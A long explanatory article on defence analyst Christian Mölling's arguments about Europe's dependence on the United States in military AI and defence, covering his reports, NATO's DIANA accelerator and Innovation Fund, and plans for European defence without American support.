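# Christian Mölling on Europe's position in military AI relative to the United States and China

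## Who Christian Mölling is and what the debate is about

Christian Mölling is a German defence analyst. He directs EDINA (European Defence in a New Age), a think tank in Berlin, and is a senior adviser at the European Policy Centre in Brussels. Much of his work is about whether European states can defend themselves if other countries lead in the technologies that decide wars. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of those technologies, and the United States and China lead in it.

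The American and Chinese leads in military AI pose different problems for Europe. European defence plans assume American forces, satellites and weapons, so an American lead hurts Europe mainly if Washington withholds something or attaches conditions to it. China is a rival and a partner of Russia, the country European armies are rearming to deter. The size of these leads is hard to measure in money. In *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Clapp (2025) puts the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI at about $1.8 billion in 2024, up from just over $600 million in 2016. China publishes too little for a firm figure, though analysts think its military may spend as much or more. Clapp's figure for Europe, €14.4 billion a year, covers all military research and development, so it cannot be compared with the American one.

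Since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, Europe has had to consider how it would defend itself without American help. SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the German government and parliament, warned decision-makers in 2026 against hoping that NATO in its current form would survive Trump's second term. Sedlák (2026) argues more mildly in *Europe's Most Urgent Question* that NATO still works for now, but that Europe urgently needs to be able to fight without Washington. Mölling, Schütz and Heinemann (2026), in *Blockieren, Abnutzen, Brechen* ("Block, wear down, break"), go further than calling for more equipment. They point out that NATO's plans follow American ideas of how to fight and will rely heavily on American capabilities for the foreseeable future. If the United States could not or would not supply these, Europeans would have to fight differently.

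*The Unfinished Military Revolution*, published in November 2026 by the Brussels research centre CSDS, makes a related argument about autonomous and networked warfare: the United States and China buy weapons to fit their own concepts of war, while Europe has no common concept and spends first on older kinds of equipment.

### From SWP to EDINA

Mölling came to technology through armaments policy and arms control. He served an apprenticeship as a communications electronics technician at Deutsche Telekom, then studied social sciences and wrote a doctorate on the EU's policies on crisis management, armaments cooperation and arms control. At SWP, where he worked from 2009 to 2015, he ran a project that collected public data on European military capabilities for the European Defence Agency. He then moved to the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation with an office in Berlin. His CV, DGAP's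 *Angaben zur Person*, lists a paper from December 2016 on the "third offset strategy" and its implications for Europe. That strategy was the Pentagon's attempt to restore its military lead through new technology, including autonomous systems, so he was working on the American lead well before the present alarm about it.

In February 2017 he became deputy director of the research institute at DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, and head of its security and defence programme. He left to direct the Europe programme of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation. He held that post from September 2024 until April 2025, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Christian Mölling*. He then took up his current posts at EDINA and in Brussels.

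EDINA began as a research series at DGAP, before the think tank of that name existed. The series was produced partly in cooperation with the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party. The first report, *European Defense in A New Age (#EDINA)* (Helmonds, Mölling and Winter, 2023), collected papers from experts in 15 European countries, who all answered the same questionnaire. The questionnaire covered how each government saw the threat, what it wanted its armed forces to be able to do, how its arms industry had responded to the war in Ukraine, and with whom it cooperated. The experts then compared their answers at a workshop. One finding was that the war had exposed divisions among European countries, which had different fears and were rearming at different speeds.

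A second report in October 2023 used much the same method to study the arms industry. The series covered more than 20 countries by its fourth report, which the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Crunch Time* summarises. Table.Media's *Top of the Table 2025* (2025) reported that Mölling was setting up his own think tank, EDINA. The October 2026 paper on NATO's strategy is the first in its series of briefings and lists a non-profit company, the Initiative für Europäische Transformation, as publisher.

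Country surveys of this kind are good evidence of what governments want and buy, but weaker evidence of how well a given technology works.

### What military AI does

Military AI is software that learns from data and that armed forces use for tasks such as recognising targets, combining sensor data, steering drones and supporting command decisions. Clapp's list of uses also includes logistics, cyber operations and sifting intelligence, although public debate tends to focus on "killer robots". NATO and the EU count AI among the "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs), new technologies that they expect to change warfare. EDTs also include autonomy, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons.

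An attack on a single vehicle shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose a surveillance drone or a satellite photographs a wood near the front. A model trained on thousands of labelled pictures of military vehicles draws a box around one patch of the image and adds a label and a score, say "rocket launcher, 0.87". The score reflects how well the patch fits what the model learned in training, so it does not prove that a launcher is there. The model may give a high score to a wooden decoy or a low one to a real launcher under an unfamiliar net, so an analyst looks at the picture or checks it against another source, such as a radio signal from the same spot.

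Other software then places the target on a digital map that headquarters and units share, with its coordinates and the time of the sighting. The map shows the commander friendly troops and available weapons. The software may also suggest a weapon by working out which launchers and drones are in range, loaded and quick enough to strike before the vehicle moves. In this example, the commander approves the strike and assigns it to a drone unit.

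Early on, enemy jamming cut the radio link to small attack drones in Ukraine and left their pilots with blank screens. According to IMI, a German group critical of rearmament, a drone equipped with AI can find and hit its target without remote control. In a simple version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen before the link fails, and the onboard computer steers the drone by keeping the marked object in the middle of the camera picture. A more ambitious drone carries its own recognition model and searches for a target by itself.

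Both drones have some autonomy, meaning that they carry out certain functions, such as navigation or target selection, without a human directing each step. The term applies both when a pilot has chosen the target by marking the vehicle and when the drone's software searches for a target and chooses it.

C4ISTAR is the military term for the chain that finds targets and directs forces. It stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. A state that wants such a chain may have to buy several quite different things, often from different suppliers.

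It needs sensors. NATO's strategy calls for a mix of radar, optical and electromagnetic sensors, and according to Mölling and colleagues, Germany is investing in space systems and has joined a NATO purchase of GlobalEye radar aircraft. It also needs military data, because civilian photo collections contain few images of objects such as camouflaged rocket launchers. *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* ("More AI for defence and resilience"), published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, calls for a secure strategic pool of data and for AI models with specifically military training. It needs these models as well, and developers can often adapt them from civilian ones, which makes them a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military applications.

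Training the model takes large amounts of computing power, and running it on board the drone requires small, light hardware. Armed forces depend on a civilian market for both. Clapp notes that companies can afford to develop the most advanced chips mainly because they first sell them commercially, for uses from computer games to AI.

Integration software combines separate feeds into one map and carries orders back out. NATO has bought an American product for this job, Palantir's Maven Smart System. The German army is introducing a command program called SitaWare, alongside new communications satellites and a large project to digitise its land forces. Mölling and colleagues judge that these German programmes are making steady progress but are not yet ready for operations. Germany therefore still lacks much of the middle of the chain, which connects sensors to weapons.

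The most familiar purchase is the weapon itself, which does not have to be a drone. Germany is negotiating with the United States to buy ground-launched Tomahawk cruise missiles for targets up to about 2,000 kilometres away.

A foreign supplier has a different degree of control over each of these parts. If the seller changes its mind, a missile already in a German depot stays there, though spare parts and targeting data may stop coming. The supplier has more control over software, which needs updates, and satellite images, which are useful only on the day they are taken. Analysts use "enablers" to mean capabilities that other forces need in order to fight, such as satellites, intelligence and air transport. Many of Europe's enablers are American, so a drone built in Bavaria could be of little use if the only satellite that can find its target belongs to a government that has decided to stay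 out of the conflict.

In practice, technological sovereignty means being able to obtain, control and adapt key technologies without another state's permission. It does not require a country to make everything at home. *Deutschlands Rüstungsbeschaffung in Zeiten transatlantischer Unsicherheiten* (2026), a paper on German arms purchases published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Greens, describes a growing concern in Germany that this or a later American government could use existing dependencies to apply political pressure.

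### Who decides: NATO, the EU and national governments

NATO is a military alliance whose members, including the United States, Canada, Britain and Turkey, promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The alliance owns little equipment itself, but it draws up war plans, agrees with each member on the forces that country should provide, and sets standards so that equipment from different countries works together.

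The strategy that NATO's supreme commander presented in October 2026 shows how this works. Allied forces would first block an invasion, then wear down the units coming up behind it, and finally break the enemy's logistics and command if the attack continued. Each step requires certain equipment, which the individual member states buy. When Mölling and colleagues compared Germany's orders with the strategy, they found that the orders already largely matched it. They also found that deliveries were slow and that some things were missing, including large numbers of cheap long-range attack drones.

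NATO also has two modest instruments for new technology. DIANA, its Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, gives start-ups grants, training and access to test sites. The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund of just over one billion euros, backed by 24 members but not the United States.

The EU is a political and economic union with power over laws, markets and a common budget. Its treaties bar that budget from paying for military operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, entered defence through industrial policy. The European Defence Fund (EDF) pays for joint research and development. More recent schemes include SAFE, which offers up to €150 billion in loans for joint purchases, and an industry programme that the Kyiv Independent's *Where drone developers see the EU getting it right, and wrong* puts at €1.5 billion. Even the European Defence Agency,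 which helps EU states cooperate, takes its direction from national defence ministers, and Académie de l'air et de l'espace's *The future of EU defence* describes it as belonging to the member states.

This division of labour fits badly with technologies like AI that have both civilian and military uses. Helmonds and colleagues observed in 2023 that EU institutions alone decide on infrastructure, technology, cyber policy and other matters that affect security, while NATO and European countries outside the EU have no direct say. They also concluded that neither organisation offers an effective framework for industrial cooperation. The fourth EDINA study proposes that NATO set the military guidelines and the EU fit its structures to them.

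Most of the money does not pass through either organisation. *Financing Europe's defence build-up* (2026), from the EU's security research institute, EUISS, puts member states' defence spending at about €418 billion in 2025, 56 per cent more than in 2022 after inflation. It also cites a forecast of €454 billion for 2026. The €1.5 billion industry programme is about a third of one per cent of either figure, even if the EU spent all of it in a single year. SAFE is much larger, but it consists of loans that national governments have to repay.

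Governments also have reasons to keep the decisions at home. Mölling and Hellmonds (2023) argue in *Security, Industry, and the Lost European Vision (#EDINA II)* that no government will act against its own economic and industrial interests, which lie in supporting national arms makers. Western European countries with large arms industries want contracts for them, while central and eastern European countries, which are closer to Russia and seldom have much of a role in joint European projects, care more about getting equipment quickly. These countries often buy American because they want to keep the United States committed to their defence.

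Germany supports European cooperation but still bought American F-35 fighters. In 2026, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung paper describes the same dilemma between building up European industry and equipping the armed forces quickly. Larger budgets do not resolve it. Helmonds and colleagues noted that tight budgets had not brought European governments closer together in the past, and thought it shortsighted to assume that more money would.

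### What Mölling has written, and for whom

Mölling writes mainly for decision-makers. His work consists of policy reports, short papers, newspaper commentaries, statements to parliamentary committees and interviews, many of them with co-authors. It runs from a 2021 report on emerging technologies, through a 2025 plan for a transition to defence without the United States, to the EDINA briefings of 2026. When he joined the Bertelsmann Stiftung, he said in the foundation's *Leadership Team for Program “Europe’s Future” complete* that relevance now depends partly on speed. Policy work of this kind relies mostly on budgets, procurement plans and the judgement of other experts, and includes few trials of AI systems.

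Mölling's DGAP CV, which runs to 2019, says he advised German ministries, parliamentary committees, NATO and the European Commission, as well as American and European defence companies and investment managers. In 2016 he advised on a conference project about defence innovation that Airbus paid for. Some of those clients would gain from more spending on European defence technology, though that doesn't refute an argument for it.

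Mölling rarely discusses AI on its own. The October 2026 briefing is typical. It treats autonomous systems and command software, along with howitzers, bridge-laying tanks and cruise missiles, as things an army needs to carry out a plan. His arguments about dependence on American weapons may well apply to American AI, but he has often made them only about weapons.

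## 2021: civilian technology and the loss of the Western edge

In November 2021 DGAP published *Promoting Technological Sovereignty and Innovation* (Mölling and Schimmel, 2021), a short report on emerging and disruptive technologies. It grew out of a workshop that May and was a contribution to the Strategic Compass, the security strategy that EU governments planned to finish in early 2022. Mölling wrote the introduction alone. A separate paper summarizes the workshop participants' views and carries a note that it does not necessarily reflect those of its compilers, Mölling and Florence Schimmel.

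The introduction is about technology in general, and AI is only one of the eight fields it lists. Mölling expected these technologies to become ready for military use over the following 20 years, and thought combinations of them would probably be the most disruptive.

### Mölling's argument

Mölling wrote that Western armed forces owe much of their power to better technology. Defence planners call this "quality over quantity", meaning that a smaller army can match a bigger one if its equipment is good enough.

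The new technologies threaten that advantage because they are mainly commercial. Companies design them for ordinary customers and compete by releasing new versions quickly, which has shortened innovation cycles, above all in information technology. New centres of innovation have also emerged, particularly in Asia. Countries outside the West can build promising civilian inventions into weapons. Mölling thought this applied more to China than to Russia, which had less capacity to challenge Western technology systematically. As these countries catch up, Western forces deter them less. The EU and NATO also have limited control over what the technologies can do and who gets them, because they come from civilian research and companies want to sell them.

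Mölling argued that success in such a competition depends on exploiting technology better and faster than rivals. Europe was badly placed to do this because it had no priorities to guide investment and its efforts were fragmented.

He also warned that people have exaggerated the role of technology in security for centuries, and that actors with vested interests use the EDT label to further their political or economic aims. He still thought the present differed from the past because the technologies were commercial and the United States and China were competing over them. The introduction is brief and gives no detailed example, such as a Chinese weapon developed from civilian technology, so support for its claims has to come from elsewhere.

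### How the argument holds up

The premise about quality has aged worst. *Defence Innovation* (Mölling and Schütz, 2021), published six months before the report, had already described the German army's worry that it lacked mass. Holding territory takes large numbers, and an enemy with precise weapons can destroy a few expensive vehicles one by one. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Mölling and Hellmonds wrote that major wars need more mass and deeper stocks than the foreign interventions of the previous two decades. Mölling put quantity first in his July 2024 chapter of *The 7Ds for Sustainability* (Benhamou, Blockmans and colleagues, 2024).

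Technology can still make up for smaller numbers. Lappas (2025), in *Adapting not emulating*, credits AI-enhanced targeting and autonomous drones with helping Ukraine offset Russia's larger forces. However, much of the value of small drones comes from having many of them.

Mölling's claim about the commercial origins of the technology was better supported. Hagebölling and Barker agreed a year later in DGAP's *Ethical and Operational* (2022), writing that nuclear power, stealth and the internet began as military projects and later found civilian uses, whereas civilian technologies are now becoming the key to military strength. David van Weel, then the NATO official responsible for emerging security challenges, joked to Sifted, a news site about start-ups, that Amazon could get a parcel to him anywhere while armed forces still ran their logistics on diesel trucks and Excel. People have also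 moved from commercial technology into defence. Torsten Reil, who co-founded the German military AI company Helsing in 2021, had earlier built a computer games company that sold for $527 million.

This part of the argument applies much better to AI than to hypersonic missiles, which have no consumer market. Mölling lists technologies with quite different origins under one label.

Venture capital figures qualify the claim that innovation has spread to Asia. Jorge Ricart (2023), in *NATO Defense Innovation and Deep Tech*, compares venture capital investment in "deep tech", meaning products based on new science or engineering that take a lot of time and money to develop. From 2020 to 2022, this investment came to $166 billion in the United States, $52 billion in Europe as a whole, $34 billion in China and $30 billion in the EU. China was slightly ahead of the EU, but the United States invested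 almost five times as much as China. The figures leave out most state funding, which matters a great deal in China. Even so, they suggest that Europe was losing its edge, though they are much weaker evidence that the West as a whole was.

Mölling and Schütz thought that Germany's competitors turned civilian inventions into weapons quickly and well, while Germany kept a "firewall" between civilian and defence research. Some German universities have pledged not to do defence research, and the federal research ministry traditionally opposed closer links. They argue that the separation makes research more expensive, because civilian and military teams duplicate each other's work and knowledge stays in separate places. They describe the German side in detail but give no examples from the competitors.

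Later evidence comes largely from Ukraine. *Künstliche Intelligenz, Halbleiter und die neue Geopolitik der Sicherheit* ("Artificial intelligence, semiconductors and the new geopolitics of security") draws on the war to argue that commercial innovation, especially in AI, enters military use too fast for the traditional methods of assessing new technology. But Ukraine is a partner of the West, so the West's rivals are not the only ones able to move this fast, and Germany's slowness looks at least partly of its own making.

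On deterrence, Mölling wrote only that the success of non-Western actors had led to a "perception" of growing erosion. The invasion of Ukraine a few months later is a poor test of whether deterrence had eroded, since Ukraine was outside NATO and no ally had promised to defend it. Mölling and Hellmonds later gave a different reason for Europe's vulnerability, writing that decades of underfunding had left major countries with "bonsai armies" that could no longer defend their own territory. An army that runs out of ammunition in a few days would deter Russia poorly even with the best software, so underfunding seems to have mattered at least as much as a shrinking technological lead.

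The point about control is plausible for software, which is easy to copy. It is weaker for the most advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Jorge Ricart describes a practical version of the problem, in which a start-up belongs to a research consortium with members from outside NATO and its work becomes classified only once it starts on a military application. By then, the start-up may have shared some of what its government wants to protect.

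The complaint about priorities is well supported. Jorge Ricart found that NATO listed nine technologies as EDTs without sorting them into "emerging" and "disruptive", although a NATO report had defined the two terms separately. Governments also disagreed about what the terms meant. In June 2026, Csernatoni (2026) wrote that the EU was still rapidly funding defence technology without a sufficiently explicit idea of the kind of war it was for.

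In February 2020 the German government named eight key technologies that it wanted to buy from national suppliers, including AI and sensors. Mölling and Schütz objected that German reforms concentrated too narrowly on digital technology and left robotics, and so the machines that the software is supposed to steer, largely to the traditional arms companies.

### The budget forecast

Mölling expected no significant increase in defence budgets in the coming years. He feared that short-term business interests would therefore determine where Europe invested in new technology and when it cooperated.

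This was a reasonable reading of German plans in 2021. Mölling and Schütz reported that the budget for procurement, maintenance, infrastructure and defence research was due to shrink from €17.2 billion in 2020 to €15.9 billion in 2024, as the government tried to return to the constitutional limit on new debt. Research and development spending had risen from €0.8 billion in 2014 to €1.55 billion in 2020. But the state paid for about 95 per cent of the German defence industry's research, so there would have been little other funding to replace any cut in public money.

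The forecast proved wrong after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Germany created a €100 billion special fund for its armed forces, and defence spending rose sharply across the EU.

Mölling's worry about investment in new technology still applied after the forecast no longer did. Hagebölling and Barker calculated that only €422 million of the special fund, less than half of one per cent, went directly to research and development on EDTs, specifically on AI. They wanted at least 2 per cent. The figure excludes new technology inside large weapons programmes, such as the combat aircraft that Germany was planning with France and Spain. They also thought that the fund barely covered the armed forces' basic needs, which helps to explain why so little was left for research.

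### What the workshop participants thought

The participants came from national ministries, EU institutions and think tanks. They considered choosing the right focus for investment even more important than investing more. They wanted technology experts and policymakers to find that focus by exploring future applications and dependencies together at EU level, and then to turn the results into roadmaps for public and private money. Some added that the results of EU investment should stay in the EU, or that producing there could be worth the higher costs.

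Several participants doubted that "dual-use" was a useful category. Almost any early-stage technology could have both civilian and military applications, so they considered it unrealistic, or even misleading, to separate the two. A method for recognising objects in pictures, for instance, might be used in a warehouse or a drone. They thought civilian and military users should both be involved from the start. The participants also wanted defence to have a place in the EU's wider technology policy, and mentioned that the EU's AI strategy had left out security and defence.

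Participants proposed buying modular systems to avoid lock-in. An army that buys a closed system has to go back to the same supplier for every improvement. If the parts have common connections, it can replace a drone's recognition software and keep the aircraft. Participants also warned against becoming so fixed on new technology that they overlooked older technology, a point close to Mölling's warning about exaggeration.

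The participants thought the EU should work with NATO on joint foresight and on standards, where NATO is good at getting members to agree and the EU is good at organising the implementation. They saw intellectual property as a possible obstacle but found no answer to it.

### How NATO's accelerator works

In October 2021, shortly before the DGAP report appeared, NATO governments agreed on their own response, which was to go ahead with DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund. Foreign ministers endorsed DIANA's charter in April 2022. DIANA opened its London office and launched three pilot challenges in 2023, according to OODA Loop's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2023).

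A challenge is a published description of a military or security problem. Companies propose solutions, and DIANA selects some of them for a programme of training and testing. According to EnSpire Oxford's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*, a company must have its headquarters in a NATO country and be majority-owned by nationals of NATO countries. Universities and non-profit groups are not yet eligible. DIANA mostly looks for technology between levels 4 and 7 on engineers' nine-level maturity scale, or roughly from a component that works in the laboratory to a prototype that works in realistic conditions. It also takes finished civilian products that a company could adapt for defence.

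DIANA gives successful applicants €100,000 on entry and a further €300,000 if they reach the second stage, according to ITAPA, a Slovak conference. The money is a grant, and DIANA takes no shares in return. Participants can also use more than 200 test centres, by NATO's count, and meet mentors and investors.

For the 2025 programme, NATO DIANA (2025) reported more than 2,600 proposals, from which it chose 72 companies and later moved 14 to the second stage. The 2026 programme drew over 3,600 proposals and had 150 places, about twice as many, but NATO DIANA (2026) announced in September that only 15 companies had advanced. If every company received the full grant for its stage, the 2026 programme paid out about €19.5 million, a very small sum next to European defence budgets.

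The 15 companies work on cybersecurity, biotechnology, communications, uncrewed vehicles, space and maritime defence. Some of their products may well include AI, but DIANA did not list it as a separate field, so its results provide little evidence about military AI.

Reaching the second stage also doesn't guarantee a sale to an army. Some participants do get contracts. NATO DIANA's *DIANA at the NATO Summit* describes one that Lobster Robotics signed with the Dutch defence ministry in 2025 to build a prototype. But DIANA can't place orders for the alliance's armies. According to Innovation Origins' *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability* (2025), DIANA's legal adviser, Thomas McSorley, told an audience in Eindhoven that nobody doubted the technology, the funding or the need, and that the hard part was connecting supply with demand.

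### The NATO Innovation Fund and its bet on drones

The NATO Innovation Fund (NIF) buys shares in young companies and in other venture funds. Governments supply the money, but an independent investment team chooses the companies on commercial grounds. The fund has a 15-year horizon, much longer than most start-ups can wait for their first large military order. Jorge Ricart questioned whether the fund's €1 billion over that period was ambitious enough, given that an EU scheme for defence innovation had nearly €2 billion for 2021 to 2027.

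In 2023 the United States, France and Canada belonged to DIANA but stayed out of the NATO Innovation Fund, mainly to avoid duplicating their national programmes. Canada joined the fund on 21 November 2026 as its 25th member and the first from North America, according to the Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). The Canadian contribution brought total commitments to more than €1.1 billion, according to Dina's *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (2026).

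The fund began with a five-person founding team. Heim (2025), in *NATO Innovation Fund refreshes its investment team*, reported that by July 2025 the second-to-last founding partner was leaving and two new partners were arriving. Two months later the fund also replaced the chair of its board. Such turnover is awkward for a venture fund because partners choose the companies and then advise them for years.

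The NATO Innovation Fund has nevertheless kept investing. In 2026 it led a $15 million round for RevEng.AI, which checks the security of AI-written software, and co-led an €11 million round for the Swedish defence company Terasi (Tech.eu, *NATO Innovation Fund co-leads €11M investment in Swedish defence tech outfit Terasi*, 2026).

The NATO Innovation Fund's investment in the drone maker Stark is on a different scale. Stark, founded in 2024, makes uncrewed systems for air, land and sea, including loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, then crash into it. The fund, already a shareholder, took part in a €500 million financing round meant to raise output to thousands of systems a month. The round was nearly half the size of the fund, so most of the money presumably came from other investors. These include the American firms Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund,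 so American capital is helping to pay for what the fund calls "sovereign defence capabilities".

Stark is a poor example of the route from civilian invention to weapon that Mölling described in 2021. It set out to make weapons, and the new investment is largely for making many more of them, which better fits his later emphasis on quantity.

In a September 2025 statement, the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) credited itself with a "step change" in investment and attitudes. It said that less than 5 per cent of European venture capital had gone into defence technologies before the fund existed, and that start-ups in defence, security and resilience raised a record €5.3 billion in 2024. The fund is the kind of interested party Mölling warned about in 2021. The rise in investment is real, but Russia's invasion and larger defence budgets are obvious alternative explanations. Sifted reported warmer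 attitudes among investors while NATO was still hiring the fund's team.

### DIANA and the fund against the 2021 criteria

Mölling does not appear to have commented publicly on either body. His 2024 chapter on arms production discusses EU industrial schemes at length but mentions neither. The 2021 report still offers some criteria for judging them.

DIANA and the fund do only moderately well at setting priorities. DIANA's challenges steer companies towards particular problems, which is close to the participants' preference for starting from a mission. But the subjects are very broad. The first three were secure information exchange, energy resilience, and sensing and tracking. The fund's field of defence, security and resilience is even broader, ranging from rockets to software.

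They are better at combining civilian and military work. DIANA's entry rules allow both, and its test centres let a civilian company find out whether its product survives military conditions. DIANA's ownership rules also provide some of the control that Mölling thought the West was losing, though they can't stop a company outside the programme from selling a similar product elsewhere.

Neither body can do much about lock-in. A grant or a shareholding doesn't oblige an army to buy equipment with open connections, since national ministries write the purchase contracts.

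DIANA's cooperation with the EU has been loose. Jorge Ricart found that DIANA and EU institutions were talking regularly in 2023 but had no clear roadmap or timetable for working together on EDTs. Möhring (2024) compared DIANA with two similar EU schemes, run by the European Commission and the European Defence Agency. She concluded that the three stood for competing visions of European defence, and that investment still fell short of stated ambitions.

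Mölling's own criterion, that Europe should exploit technology better and faster than its rivals, is the hardest to meet. DIANA and the fund can help a company develop a product to sell, but sales then depend on defence ministries. John Ridge, the fund's chief adoption officer, told SpaceDaily that ministries needed to make it easier for start-ups to compete for contracts.

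## 2024 and 2025: industrial policy and defence without the United States

By 2024 Germany had committed far more money to defence than Mölling had expected three years earlier, but its arms industry could not deliver quickly enough. *Eine Industriepolitik für die Rüstung* ("An industrial policy for armaments"), a short DGAP memo published that April (Mölling and Schütz 2024), described an enormous gap between the country's military goals and its industrial capacity. Governments buying weapons had cared most about quality and cost for decades after the Cold War, but time was now the priority because Germany had to be able to make its full contribution to NATO by 2030 at the latest.

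Two rules from calmer times held companies back. The state had to keep renegotiating prices, which made lasting supply agreements difficult, and companies could not build weapons before they had a buyer. They needed a signed contract before they could expand production, but the government had already overcommitted the 2024 defence budget, which ruled out new contracts that year. Companies anticipated this, so supply chains broke down again, price offers expired, and some plants shut down or switched to other customers.

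Mölling and Schütz set three conditions for closing the gap. First, the government had to say what it wanted from the arms industry and rank those goals against its others. This included deciding what industry should supply from Germany and what it should get from abroad. The condition was a narrower version of Mölling's 2021 call for priorities.

It also had to coordinate its policies on industry, exports and cooperation with other countries. These affect one another. A company that is not allowed to export, for example, has fewer orders to pay for a second production line. The memo proposed either a coordinator with executive powers across ministries or a single ministry in charge of everything.

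The last condition was enough money, which they thought Germany could not raise with its existing model of public revenue. They proposed a "security decade", a ten-year agreement between the federal government, the states and the parliaments that would outlast individual elections.

They gave no figure for the size of the gap, so it is hard to tell how much of it Germany has since closed. They advised Germany to order proven weapons that factories could produce quickly in large numbers, since existing technology would usually be good enough against Russia, and then to improve those weapons step by step. The memo does not mention AI. Its only reference to digital technology is a remark that faster digitalisation would help the economy.

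### Innovation in small steps

Mölling applied the same reasoning to the EU in his July 2024 chapter for Benhamou and colleagues. New combat systems take 10 to 15 years to develop and may still fail. He wanted the EU to leave complex weapons to national governments and subsidise production of things that already work, so that armies would have enough of them within five years. Innovation would continue in "smaller, but faster steps", and buyers would accept an imperfect product if it arrived on time and could be improved later.

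This approach suits software well because developers can update it on equipment already in service. Mölling does not make this point himself, and AI does not come up in the chapter.

The volume does discuss AI in a chapter by Ionela Maria Ciolan, who wants a European version of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, and lists AI among the most important technologies. DARPA had a budget of $3.8 billion in 2022, while all EU member states together spent €3.5 billion on defence research and technology. The agency she proposes would back projects that might well fail, which is close to the opposite of Mölling's advice for the next five years. Europe could do both, but the two approaches would compete for money and engineers. In another chapter, Daniel Fiott accepts that most major systems started now will take 10 to 20 years, and treats this as a reason to start immediately.

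Mölling had little faith in the EU's ability to steer any of this. He calculated that the EU's own defence industry programmes would average €1.64 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, about 2 per cent of the roughly €81 billion that EU states invested in defence in 2023. He complained that the European Commission had published no evaluations showing that its earlier programmes had worked. He suggested more practical services, such as an online marketplace where armies could buy fuel and ammunition. He wanted Europeans to build capabilities that worked without American support or filled the gaps that an American absence would create.

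### Leadership before weapons

Mölling and Schütz (2025) published *Managing the Transatlantic Divorce*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, in March 2025, days after Trump's public clash with President Zelenskyy of Ukraine. They argued that Europe had to prepare to deter Russia, defend itself and support Ukraine with limited or no American help. It would have to replace American firepower, enablers and nuclear deterrence.

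Mölling and Schütz thought some European leaders had persuaded themselves that defending Europe without the United States was a matter of buying equipment. In their view, Europe first had to replace American political and military leadership, which was harder. For decades Washington had proposed the initiatives and the Europeans had responded. Unless someone else had the ability and authority to lead, they wrote, more weapons would be useless, because nobody would have decided what to buy, which plans to buy it for, or who could authorise its use.

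In *Defence*, an article on a "plan B" for NATO, Mölling and Schütz (2026) noted that eastern members want to stop a Russian attack inside Russia, while older western members tend to fear Russia less. If Russian troops entered Lithuania and a German missile could reach their supply depot in Russia, someone would have to decide within hours whether to fire it, and allies might disagree.

No single European country could take over the American role, so the 2025 commentary proposed a group called E5+, made up of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, with other willing countries and, where necessary, EU institutions. Ukraine had to be involved too. Mölling and Schütz said the members would need to decide how to share authority but did not suggest how, so it is unclear whether three of the five could overrule the other two.

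The diagnosis has good support. In *A European Way of War Without the United States*, Stewart (2026), a land warfare specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, examined a deliberately severe case in which Europe has to fight immediately with no American participation. Stewart found that European NATO members match or exceed Russia in several categories of equipment. Above all, they would lose integration, because the United States connects sensors to weapons, sets most of the technical standards in practice, and supplies many of the experienced staff who plan campaigns.

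But his historical examples make the proposed remedy look difficult. At the end of the Kosovo war in 1999, the American general commanding NATO's forces ordered British troops to block the Russians at Pristina airport, and the British commander refused. That happened with the United States firmly in charge. Without American leadership, Stewart expects Britain, France, Germany and Poland, all members of the E5, to compete for the senior posts.

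Washington has also begun to choose its own partners. In June 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, met representatives of Norway, Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands, Germany and Poland, according to *NATO 3.0* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. The American defence secretary called these countries "a small group of strong Allies". Only Germany and Poland appear in both groups.

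### A NATO run by Europeans

Mölling and Schütz wanted to keep using NATO rather than create a new military organisation. NATO already had headquarters and procedures for turning political goals into military options, and it included Britain, Norway and Turkey, which the EU could not simply bring in. They thought it could keep working even if the United States stopped taking part, with the other allies settling some matters in informal groups. European officers would replace departing American staff. Europeans would have to buy out the American share of NATO's infrastructure or build something separate only if Washington became hostile.

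So far the change has been more orderly than that. Under the "NATO 3.0" concept that Colby presented in February 2026, Europeans take primary responsibility for conventional defence and the United States remains in the alliance. OSW reports that European officers will lead all three of NATO's joint force commands, while American generals will run the land, sea and air commands. The supreme commander is still American. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, warns that a continuing review of American forces in Europe could lead to the withdrawal or reassignment of rapid response units.

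The nuclear question is further from a European answer. Mölling and Schütz listed four options:

- The United States continues to provide NATO's nuclear deterrent.
- A few European states provide one for the rest.
- Europe relies on conventional weapons, plus what France and Britain already have.
- The United States and Europe provide a new mix of nuclear and conventional deterrence.

They thought the two options involving the United States might have to be ruled out because it had so badly damaged trust in its guarantees. But building a European deterrent would take time, giving Russia an opportunity in the meantime, and South Korea's experience showed how hard it is to rely on conventional weapons alone. NATO 3.0 keeps the American guarantee, which is the first option. In their 2026 article, Mölling and Schütz pointed out that as long as Washington offers nuclear protection, it will also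 claim a say over conventional war.

Other analysts worried about moving too fast. A policy brief from DGAP, Mölling's former employer, favoured transferring responsibility gradually to avoid eroding NATO's credibility and raising the risk of a wider war. The disagreement was limited, since Mölling and Schütz also preferred a transition coordinated with Washington. Some Europeans feared that discussing an American withdrawal would bring it about. That objection became much weaker in May 2026, when the United States itself announced that it would commit fewer forces to NATO.

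### What Europe would have to build

The 2025 plan named four priorities: air defence, deep precision strike, land warfare, and command and control. Deep precision strike means hitting targets such as depots and headquarters far behind the front. Europe would also need about two more army corps, or 100,000 to 120,000 people, to stop a Russian invasion early and retake lost ground.

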